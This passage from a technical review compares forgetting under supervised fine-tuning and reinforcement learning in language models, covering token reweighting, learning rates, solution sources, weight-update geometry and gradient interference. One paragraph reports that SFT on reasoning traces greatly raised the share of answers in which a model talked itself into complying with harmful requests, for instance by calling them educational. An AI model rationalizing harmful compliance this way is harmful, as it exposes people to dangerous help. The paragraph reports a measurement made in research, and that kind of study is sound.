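A milder approach caps how fast a token's probability can rise. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with the clipping used in PPO. If the limit is 28% per round of updates, a token with probability 0.01 hits the cap at 0.0128, while a token above 0.78 can never hit it because no probability exceeds 1. The tokens that hit the cap were mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The same kind of words filled the unfinished resignation email in the study by Huan and colleagues. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* reports that clipping reduced forgetting by 11.54%, a modest effect compared with the results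 from masking.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the weights in DFT and EAFT are never negative. Both methods can therefore weaken the imitation of a bad token, but they can't lower its probability the way RL lowers the probability of wrong answers.

### Smaller steps for every token

All these methods reduce the total size of the updates, so a lower learning rate might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes. They compared ordinary SFT with their reweighting method, TALR, which gives a token of probability $p$ the weight $p^{1/\tau}$. TALR adjusts $\tau$ to the difficulty of each batch and keeps every weight at 0.01 or above. The general score is the average of scores on IFEval, school mathematics and programming.

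| Method | Learning rate | Medical calculation | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.558 | 0.381 |
| TALR | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.542 | 0.502 |
| SFT | $10^{-6}$ | 0.534 | 0.692 |
| TALR | $10^{-6}$ | 0.501 | 0.717 |

Compared with SFT at the higher learning rate, reweighting recovered 0.12 on the general score, and lowering the rate for all tokens recovered 0.31. Each change lowered the medical calculation score by about 0.02. In this experiment, the overall step size mattered more than how improbable tokens were treated. Fixing $\tau$ at 1, which gives almost the same weights as DFT, failed at the higher rate. Qwen3-4B never scored above 0.217 in medical calculation with that setting, compared with 0.583 for TALR.

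Lin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the damage. If training improves the new task by a fixed amount $\Delta$, then under their assumptions the loss on old data is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so this bound never guarantees zero forgetting. Both constants grow with the size of the updates on improbable tokens. A related theorem says that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of improbable tokens per example. If one dataset has four times as many of them as another, training on it needs steps half as large for the same protection. This agrees with a result on product classification, where models that learned only the final label, with no reasoning before it, tolerated the higher learning rate.

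A lower learning rate sometimes reduces forgetting by reducing learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained models to answer in Galician and counted how often the new answers beat or tied with those of the original model, which scores 50% by definition. With ordinary SFT, Qwen3-4B scored 89.0% and dropped 14.3 points on general benchmarks. A small learning rate cut the drop to 0.7 points but also lowered the Galician score to 77.5%, which removed nearly a third of the gain over the original model. For a second model, the small rate cut the drop from 8.5 points to 1.8 and lowered the Galician score only from 97.0% to 94.0%. DFT did slightly better than the small rate on Qwen3-4B, scoring 80.0% in Galician and gaining 2.4 points on the general benchmarks. The choice of which tokens get smaller steps therefore had some effect here, but either method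 gave most of the benefit.

The trade-off was worse for Self-SFT in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting but never reached the new-task score achieved at $10^{-4}$. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) finds that the learning rate also changes which abilities suffer, and that the pattern differs between models and tasks, so no single rate is safe for all of them.

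### Better solutions and longer training

With long thinking traces, a lower learning rate can do more harm to a model's other abilities, as Ren and colleagues found after a single pass over their mathematics traces. Small steps over a short run could leave the model in the early phase of training, when answers are too long and scores are low.

The same study shows how much the solutions matter when the training settings stay fixed. It paired the same problems with two sets of short solutions. Qwen3-32B wrote one set, and the researchers removed its thinking passages. People wrote the other set, which was of mixed quality and often skipped steps. The table gives IFEval scores.

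| Model | Before training | Solutions by Qwen3-32B | Solutions by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 64.2 | 71.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.8 | 63.7 | 37.8 |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Base | 51.1 | 52.6 | 39.1 |

The choice of solutions changed scores by 13 to 26 points. InternLM, which does not come from Qwen's developer, shows the same pattern, so the effect is probably not just a Qwen student assigning higher probability to a Qwen teacher's style. The human solutions come from NuminaMath, the collection used for DFT's main results, so DFT's large lead over SFT may be partly due to training data on which SFT does poorly.

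More varied problems also helped. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 63.4 on IFEval after eight passes over 2,500 problems with thinking traces, and 68.9 after eight passes over about 20,000. Both runs made the same number of updates, but the second used larger batches and so processed eight times as much text. For a fixed amount of text, repetition was better than variety. One pass over the 20,000 problems, with the same number of updates and about as much text as the first run, gave only 59.8.

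Some abilities declined even after SFT on good traces. Ren and colleagues counted answers to harmful requests in which the model reasoned its way to complying, for instance by calling the request educational. These made up 6.3% of answers before training, 31.0% after SFT on the short Qwen solutions and 67.3% after SFT on the same solutions with their thinking passages.

Longer training doesn't always bring recovery either. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calibrated the learning rate for each model and task, and IFEval scores still fell with more passes in about half the cases. When Qwen3-8B learned to answer customer support requests, its IFEval score fell from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. Scores on the new tasks stopped improving after about two passes, so further training had no benefit to offset the loss. The recovery that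 Ren and colleagues saw may need long reasoning traces, which take many passes to learn, or a base model without instruction training, which has less instruction-following skill to lose.

### Comparisons at equal new-task performance

The gap between SFT and RL can't be split into one part due to step size and another due to data, because the two interact. Under Lin and colleagues' theorem, the safe step size depends on how many improbable tokens the data contains. Typical comparisons also change step size and data together, since RL is usually run at much lower learning rates than SFT, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*.

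Still, either the learning rate or the source of the solutions can account for a loss as large as many of those that researchers attribute to SFT itself. Lowering the learning rate removed 79% of the forgetting in one Galician model and 95% in the other, though the second model also learned substantially less. Changing only the source of the solutions shifted IFEval scores by 13 to 26 points in the study by Ren and colleagues, and by about 16 points in the previous section's comparison of GPT-4o's solutions with a GRPO model's.

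Shenfeld and colleagues matched models by their new-task scores in *RL's Razor* and found that RL still forgot less than SFT. Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT forgot more than GRPO at a similar gain. The SFT method in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), which keeps the model near a reference that moves during training, preserved more general ability than a milder form of SFT with comparable new-task scores.

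These matched comparisons started from instruction-tuned models. The gap may be smaller for base models, given the recovery and mixed results against GRPO that Ren and colleagues reported. Stopping early probably explains more of the 32-point gap in the study by Huan and colleagues than too high a learning rate does.

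## Where in the weights each method makes its changes

Step size and training data affect how far a model's weights move. Where they move may matter too, because some directions in a weight matrix influence its output much more than others. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of training. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers.

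Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, one of them on-policy RL, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as those from the first runs on every test, and over 90% of their weights ended up the same. The researchers suggested that RL might preserve old abilities because it changes so few weights.

### How rounding hides small changes

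They counted a weight as unchanged if training moved it by no more than 0.00001, so a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count but treated a weight as unchanged only if its stored 16-bit value stayed exactly the same. SFT had left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RL about 36% to 92%.

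| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, thinking traces | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL | 79.9% |
| The 8B model after that SFT | RL | 69.5% |
| 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | RL, five runs | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

The two 14B models in the table are the ones that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics.

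Much of this sparsity comes from the 16-bit rounding that Shenfeld and colleagues pointed to. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stay the same. The bfloat16 format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical RL learning rate, one step of Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

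Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up. In a GRPO run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same from one update to the next, compared with over 99% of the 16-bit weights.

The learning rate therefore has a large effect on how sparse an update looks. When Zhu and colleagues raised it in an RL run, most of the sparsity disappeared. SFT normally uses higher rates than RL (50 times higher for the 14B pair), which must explain part of the gap in the table.

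The training data also affect how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO variant had almost no effect on the share of unchanged weights (69.8% with the penalty, 68.8% without).

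Zhu and colleagues point out that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit copy of the weights keeps accumulating changes. If a weight's stored value is the same after thousands of steps, its updates must have been weak or have cancelled out. Something must also determine which weights accumulate visible changes.

### A theory in three steps

Their answer is the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate limits how far a single step can move the model's outputs. As in the theorem in *RL's Razor*, an RL step aims at a reweighted version of the current model's own distribution, which is usually close. Clipping has a similar effect when there is no KL penalty. Suppose a step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $K$. For small $K$, the change $\Delta W$ in any weight matrix then satisfies, approximately,

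$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to any direction in which the weights move. This limit applies to each step separately. In a run with clipping but no KL penalty, the KL divergence still rose steadily as the steps added up.

The second gate concerns the structure that pre-training has given each matrix. Let $\sigma_k$ be the $k$-th largest singular value of the original matrix, and let $\Theta_k$ be the largest angle by which the space of its top $k$ directions turns. A classical theorem by Wedin, combined with the first gate, gives

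$$\sin\Theta_k \;\le\; \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\delta/\mu_W}}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the change, $\delta$ is the limit on the KL divergence that this matrix can contribute, and $\mu_W$ is the matrix's own version of $\mu$. In words, the rotation is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between the last singular value inside the group and the first one outside it. If a matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, a change of size 0.1 can turn its top direction by at most 0.6 degrees. If the values are 10 and 9.8, the same change could turn it by 30 degrees.

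Zhu and colleagues also propose that the pretrained structure steers RL's steps away from the principal directions and towards directions where the loss has lower curvature. The bound doesn't imply this, because it holds for any small change, including a small SFT step, and limits rotation without determining the direction of the change. The evidence for steering therefore has to come from measurements.

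The third gate is rounding, which hides small changes and makes the update look sparser than it is. A larger weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves, which complicates several of the measurements.

### Rotation, drift and principal weights

Zhu and colleagues compared principal directions and singular values before and after training in three groups of models, including the 14B pair. RL consistently rotated the directions less than SFT did and left the singular values almost unchanged.

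Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated these measurements on Qwen3-8B and added on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. In the table, spectral drift is the size of the change in the singular values divided by the size of the original singular values.

| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
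| Rotation in a representative layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift, order of magnitude | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Share of changed weights that were among the 30% closest to zero | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

Distillation falls between SFT and RL on every measure. In runs with other teachers, other student sizes and programming data, distillation left between 48.6% and 57.1% of the weights unchanged.

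The SFT column isn't a fair comparison, however. SFT started from the base model and ran for about 5,000 steps at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Distillation and RL started from the finished SFT model and used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with about 300 steps for distillation and 1,000 for RL. In the 14B pair, both methods started from the same model and RL again rotated the directions less, but the learning rates were even further apart.

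Both groups examined which individual weights change, using what are called principal weights. To identify these, they rebuilt each matrix from its top principal directions alone and marked the entries with the largest values. The weights that RL visibly changed included fewer principal weights, and more of the weights closest to zero, than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL avoids principal weights while SFT targets them.

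Rounding could produce much of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and large weights need bigger changes to register. We can test this using the last row of the table. SFT changed about 93% of the weights in the matrices examined, so its score in that row had to fall between 25% and 32%, wherever the changes were concentrated. Its score of 31.9% was close to the maximum. The figures imply that SFT changed roughly 98% of the weights closest to zero and 90% of the rest, while RL changed roughly 68% and 11% of the same two groups. Both methods therefore left large weights unchanged more often than small ones, as we would expect from rounding.

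Zhu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by running RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with half of its weights frozen. After 320 steps, the average mathematics score was 53.8 when only the principal half was trained, 55.4 when only the other half was trained, and 57.4 when all weights were trained. The principal weights were thus slightly less useful for RL than the other half, but the experiment didn't measure forgetting.

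### Agreement between runs and a scrambled layer

Five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both of two runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the matrices of one middle layer, the overlap averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows or columns.

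The chance figure assumes that all weights in a matrix are equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights more likely to change in every run. With the proportions from the RL run on Qwen3-8B, two runs that shared only this tendency to change small weights would have an overlap of about 0.36, compared with 0.16 from the chance formula. A gap between 0.58 and 0.43 could therefore arise even if nothing steered the changes away from principal directions.

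To test whether the pretrained geometry influences which weights RL changes, Zhu and colleagues scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. They multiplied the matrices that carry information into and out of the attention heads by a rotation, and in one of the layers they also reordered the heads. Each layer still computed exactly the same function. After RL, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the scrambled layers and stayed high in all the others. They take this as strong causal evidence that the geometry does influence the updates.

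The test shows only that the positions of visible changes depend on how the pretrained weights are laid out. If the heads are reordered and RL changes the same heads as before, the changes appear in new positions and the overlap drops. Similarly, a rotation rewrites the matrix in new coordinates but keeps its singular values. Under plain gradient descent, a rotated layer would learn exactly the same thing as the original, with its changes written in the new coordinates. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so the changes it makes would differ somewhat. To show that RL avoids principal directions, one would have to compare the updates after undoing the scrambling.

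### A 16-dimensional bottleneck

Shen and colleagues also tracked the stable rank of the updates during training. Stable rank, $\|\Delta W\|_F^2 / \|\Delta W\|_2^2$, is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the update. It stayed low throughout distillation, grew during SFT and shrank during RL. Distillation moved the weights considerably further than RL did, so its low stable rank wasn't a result of the weights barely changing.

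They then paused each run about a fifth of the way through, found the 16 main input directions of the update so far, and projected all later gradients onto them. On-policy distillation learned as well as it had without this restriction, while SFT did clearly worse. They conclude that distillation settles early into a small set of directions that is sufficient for the rest of its training.

The choice of 16 dimensions favoured distillation, because the researchers based it on the stable rank of distillation's early updates. SFT spreads its update over more directions, so the same limit removes more of it. The limit also may not have fully confined the updates to those 16 dimensions. It applied to the gradient, and Adam rescales each entry separately, which can move the step outside them.

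In another run, the teacher wrote the answers instead of the student. The update became modestly larger, but the stable rank hardly changed. If training on its own answers protects a model, a low stable rank can't be the reason, because distillation keeps the stable rank low even when the teacher writes the answers. Shen and colleagues tested only on reasoning benchmarks, so we don't know how much the model forgot in either run.

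### Does the location of an RL update affect forgetting?

Most of this work measures the geometry of the weight changes but not how much general ability the model keeps. The 14B pair is a partial exception because Huan and colleagues had tested both models. The model whose principal directions rotated more also lost far more general ability. But the models also differed in learning rate, data and other ways, so this pair alone can't show whether the rotation caused the loss.

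Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that neither sparsity nor the size of the weight change explains forgetting well. But they didn't test how much of the change lay along principal directions, so their results don't rule out an effect of location.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, kept only the largest singular component of each RL update and scaled it up to the size of the full update. Scores on instruction following, general knowledge and safety mostly fell by about 3 to 7 points compared with the full RL model. The researchers conclude that the discarded components maintain these abilities.

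The paper's baseline score, however, suggests that the enlarged component damaged an ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.7 on IFEval before the update, 78.2 with the full RL update and 74.6 with only the enlarged component. The discarded components may have offset some of that damage in the full update, or enlarging the component may have caused it.

A third approach is to push RL towards the principal directions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and several kinds of low-rank adapter. PiSSA, an adapter built from the principal directions, lowered the IFEval score from 54.3 to 48.7. GeoRA, built mainly from small and non-principal weights, lowered it only to 53.7 and learned slightly more mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 80.0 before training, 74.8 after PiSSA and 78.7 after GeoRA. This is fairly good evidence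 that location matters even when the training method stays the same. (The published results do contain one oddity. For both models, full fine-tuning has exactly the same scores as the base model on three other benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.)

### Keeping SFT away from the principal directions

If RL forgets less because it avoids principal directions, SFT should also forget less when it has to avoid them. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a mild version of this by penalizing changes within the top 768 directions of each matrix. The table shows average scores after SFT on mathematics traces.

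| Model | Task group | Before training | SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | General | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty reduced rotation and cut the loss of general ability by about half in the larger model but only by a quarter in the smaller one. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives improbable tokens less weight, preserved more general ability than the penalty in both models, though the models learned less mathematics with it. It also tended to shift their internal activations the most, so larger activation shifts again did not correspond to more forgetting.

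Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, imposed a much stricter limit. Their method, Subspace Tuning, replaces every optimiser step $\Delta W$ with

$$(I - U_k U_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_k V_k^\top),$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the top $k$ output and input directions of the original matrix. This removes any part of the step that reads from a protected direction or writes to one. They protected 99% of the directions in each matrix and trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces in science, medicine, pathology and finance.

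With this limit, SFT lost about one point of general ability on average. In a separate test on science traces, ordinary SFT lost 30 to 40 points at every model size, while Subspace Tuning stayed within about 1% of the base model at 8 billion parameters and above. To match ordinary SFT on the new tasks in all four domains, Chavan and colleagues recalculated the protected directions every ten steps, which lowered general ability by another 3 to 5 points. Even so, SFT on teacher traces kept most of the general ability it normally loses, without using a reward or the model's own answers.

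The method also kept the model 2 to 4 times closer to the base model in KL divergence on ordinary text. This fits the view that a model forgets more as its outputs move further from the base model's, but adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't have the same effect. A weak penalty didn't prevent forgetting, and a strong one suppressed learning without preserving old abilities.

It is less clear whether old abilities survive because the protected directions are the principal ones. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, protecting 99% of the directions leaves 41 free on each side. A step can then change the matrix in only 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent ways, out of nearly 17 million. A limit this tight might preserve old abilities whichever 41 directions were left free. The natural control would be to restrict the updates to a random subspace of the same size.

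A comparison with OPLoRA, an earlier adapter method, supports the same conclusion. OPLoRA also keeps its update entirely out of the protected directions, but its standard form protects only the top 16 to 128. That version caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT but still reduced general ability by at least 18 points on average. Raising its protection to 99% recovered much of the difference. This suggests that most of the damage does not come through the leading few directions, since protecting those was not enough to prevent it.

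Chavan and colleagues ran a small experiment that distinguishes where the weights change from how much harm the change does. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on eight examples and measured how much worse it became at predicting ordinary sentences.

| Where the limit applied | Share of change in protected directions | Increase in loss on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
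| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and then the step | 0% | 3.28 |
| The step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Two of the methods made no changes in the protected directions, yet one of them did 25 times as much damage as the other. That method also did more damage than the one that put 69% of its change in those directions. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to badly scaled steps, so forgetting still depends on step size even when a method avoids the protected directions entirely.

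Training the smallest directions can also cause forgetting. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the largest or smallest singular components caused more forgetting than fine-tuning those in between, especially in long runs or at high learning rates. This seems to contradict Subspace Tuning, which trains only in the smallest directions. The results probably differ because an adapter can start from the smallest components and then drift into others, whereas Subspace Tuning removes this drift at every step.

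Protection can also be uneven across old tasks. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, trained models on several tasks in sequence and found that limiting updates to a subspace improved average retention, but different limits protected different old tasks best. Mixing in examples from the old tasks protected them more evenly. The unevenness makes sense because singular values are computed from the weights alone, so they don't show which directions a particular old task uses.

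## What subtracting the average reward does to the updates

Training on one task can damage another when the two tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. If a training step moves the weights by $\eta g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for task $i$, the objective of another task $j$ changes by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$. The step makes task $j$ worse if this product is negative, helps it if the product is positive, and has little effect if the product is near zero. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu and colleagues argue that these products are much closer to zero in RL than in SFT, partly because the advantages for one prompt add up to zero.

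### The part of the gradient that cancels

Suppose GRPO samples $G$ answers to a prompt. Write $S_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$ for the direction that makes answer $k$ more probable, $\bar S$ for the average of these directions over the group, and $\delta_k = S_k - \bar S$ for what is particular to each answer. The gradient is then

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k S_k = \bar S \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k + \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k \delta_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k \delta_k.$$

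The term with $\bar S$ vanishes because the advantages add up to zero, so RL learns only from the differences between answers. This term does not cancel in SFT, which *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* describes as RL with a constant reward of 1 and a baseline of zero.

Take a network with only two weights and a group of four answers.

| Answer | $S_k$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | 1 | +1 |
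| 2 | (10, 3) | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | (10, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (10, −3) | 0 | −1 |

Weighting by the advantages cancels the large first component, which all four answers share, and gives an average of (0, 2). Weighting by the raw rewards does not cancel it and gives (5, 1). If another task had the gradient (−1, 0), the raw-reward step would harm it, while the GRPO step would not affect it.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the average interference between two tasks cannot exceed $M_i M_j$ in SFT or $V_i V_j$ in GRPO, where $M$ is the typical length of $S$ for the teacher's answers and $V$ is the typical length of $\delta$ for the model's own. They measured $M$ at about 7.1 and $V$ at about 0.01, so the limits are roughly 50 for SFT and 0.0001 for GRPO. SFT's actual interference could still be well below its limit.

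### How much there is to cancel

For a model's own answers, the shared part is mostly sampling noise. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

This is why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes. In a group of 16 independent samples, $\bar S$ would be about a quarter as long as a typical $S_k$ and would point in a different direction each time. Subtracting the average reward makes the steps less noisy, but it doesn't remove any direction that persists from step to step. For a teacher's answers, however, the expected $S$ is not zero, and SFT learns from this average.

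In a supplementary argument, Zhu and colleagues assume that every $S$ consists of one large component, shared by all answers and tasks, plus a small remainder. The cosine similarity between tasks (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) would then be close to 1. They measured about 0.1 for SFT and 0.001 for RL, so the assumption doesn't hold for either method.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the subtraction. Before any subtraction, the typical length of $S$ was about 7.1 for the teacher's answers and 0.1 for the model's own, a 70-fold difference. Subtracting the group average reduced the length for the model's own answers to 0.01. This tenfold drop is surprising, because with exact sampling from the model, the subtraction would reduce the length by only about 3% in groups of 16. The drop was possibly larger because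 they sampled at a low temperature and cut off unlikely tokens, which makes probable tokens appear more often than the model's probabilities imply.

### Training on four tasks in turn

Zhu and colleagues tested interference directly by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, code and logic, in that order. They used LoRA and no KL penalty.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
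|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, one task after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL, one task after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
| SFT, all tasks mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| RL, all tasks mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |

In the sequential runs, the reported average relative change across the four tests was −23.1% for SFT and +24.9% for RL. Most of the SFT decline came from logic, where the score fell from 31 to 9, a relative loss of 71%. Without logic, the SFT average is −7.2%.

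The logic result is also a strange example of forgetting, because logic was the last task in the sequence and no later training could have overwritten it. SFT on logic alone raised the score to 35, so the earlier stages must have left the model in a state where the same kind of training no longer worked. SFT on science alone had already cut the logic score to 10.

However, the gap does not depend on that one test. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the 1.5B model lost an average of 8.3 points over six benchmarks with sequential SFT and gained 10.2 with sequential RL. A 7B model lost 11.7 points with SFT and gained 7.5 with RL. SFT and RL used different training problems in mathematics and code, so the gradient formulas were not the only difference between them.

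### Small updates and near-zero similarity

The SFT updates had an average length of 7.4, about 250 times the RL average of 0.03. The SFT learning rate was only 3.3 times higher ($10^{-5}$ versus $3\times10^{-6}$). In a different set of LoRA runs, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev et al., 2026) found that a learning rate ten times higher made the update only about three times longer. The learning rate therefore explains little of the gap in update length.

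Smaller gradients don't explain it well either. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so making every gradient a thousand times smaller would hardly change the steps. Cancellation between steps is a better candidate. A thousand equal steps in one direction end a thousand step lengths from the start, but in random directions they typically end only about 32 away. RL's gradients are noisier than SFT's, so more of its movement may cancel. The number of steps may also have differed.

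Zhu and colleagues then compared the updates for different tasks. The cosine similarity between updates ranged from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value for SFT, with some pairs pointing in opposite directions, and was about 0.00001 for RL. They conclude that RL puts different skills into nearly separate directions. But two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so we would expect a similarity as low as RL's from any two unrelated updates.

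Two results from Nikolich and colleagues show why low similarity between updates is weak evidence that they teach different skills. They trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with DAPO, and the two updates had a similarity of −0.16, so RL updates can be nearly perpendicular even when they teach the same task. They also ran the same SFT training from two random seeds and got similarities of 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet models with weights between those of the two runs worked as well as either, which suggests that both runs had found essentially the same solution. LoRA starts from a random matrix, and that alone can make the weights of two runs look different.

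High similarity does not always mean conflict either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out that related tasks naturally have gradients with positive similarity. In that paper's training on different wordings of the same task, the gradients had high overall similarity even though they pushed many individual weights in opposite directions.

Adding the updates together is a better test than measuring their similarity, because it shows how they affect performance. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 1.5B model on each task, updating all weights, and then added each method's four updates to the original model. The combined RL model scored 6.6 points above the original on average, compared with 9.3 for the separate RL models on their own tasks. The combined SFT model scored 9.2 points below the original, although the separate SFT models had gained 5.5. Leaving one task's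 update out of the RL sum lowered the score on that task by 7.1 points and raised scores on the others by 0.6. The RL updates therefore contain usable and largely separate skills, even though they are no more similar to one another than chance would predict.

Some RL updates still interfere with each other. Adding the mathematics update to a model trained with RL on logic games, such as Sudoku and mazes, made it 4 points worse at mathematics and 6 points worse at the games than the models trained on each separately. The code and games updates interfered in a similar way. The advantages add up to zero in all these runs, so the cancellation can't explain why some pairs interfere and others don't. It also can't explain why RL on mathematics alone had a large effect on another task, raising the science score from 34.9 to 42.5.

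### Advantages that shrink as a model improves

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, attribute RL's milder interference partly to the size of the advantages. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, subtracting the average reward gives correct answers an advantage of $1-p$ and wrong answers an advantage of $-p$. The average absolute advantage is then $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. RL's updates therefore become very small once the model has learned enough, whereas SFT, they argue, keeps updating the model at full strength.

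GRPO weakens this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the average to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. The division fixes the variance of the advantages within each group that has both correct and wrong answers, so the remaining effect comes from such groups becoming rarer. With 16 answers per group, 81% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 90%, and 15% at 99%. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that gradients shrank during RL on every task it studied, although their sizes differed widely between tasks.

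The contrast with SFT is weaker than it sounds, because SFT's gradients also shrink on examples the model has already learned. In addition, the proof concerns a model whose reward approaches the maximum, while the models in these experiments scored only about 65 on mathematics.

Ren and colleagues measured updates of length 6.50 for SFT on mathematics, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for RL. The first drop came with a change in who wrote the answers, and neither SFT run used a baseline. RL's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's, which could account for much of the second drop.

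Ren and colleagues also merged models trained on five different tasks, two at a time. With simple averaging, SFT models lost 22% of their performance and RL models 17%. With TIES, a merging method that discards small changes and resolves disagreements in sign, the losses were 19% and 7.1%. But these results favor RL, because they had fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following before RL, so any two RL models already shared those skills. The other two tasks give a fairer comparison.

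| Task and merging method | Loss, SFT models | Loss, RL models |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, averaging | 65% | 56% |
| Logic puzzles, TIES | 58% | 24% |
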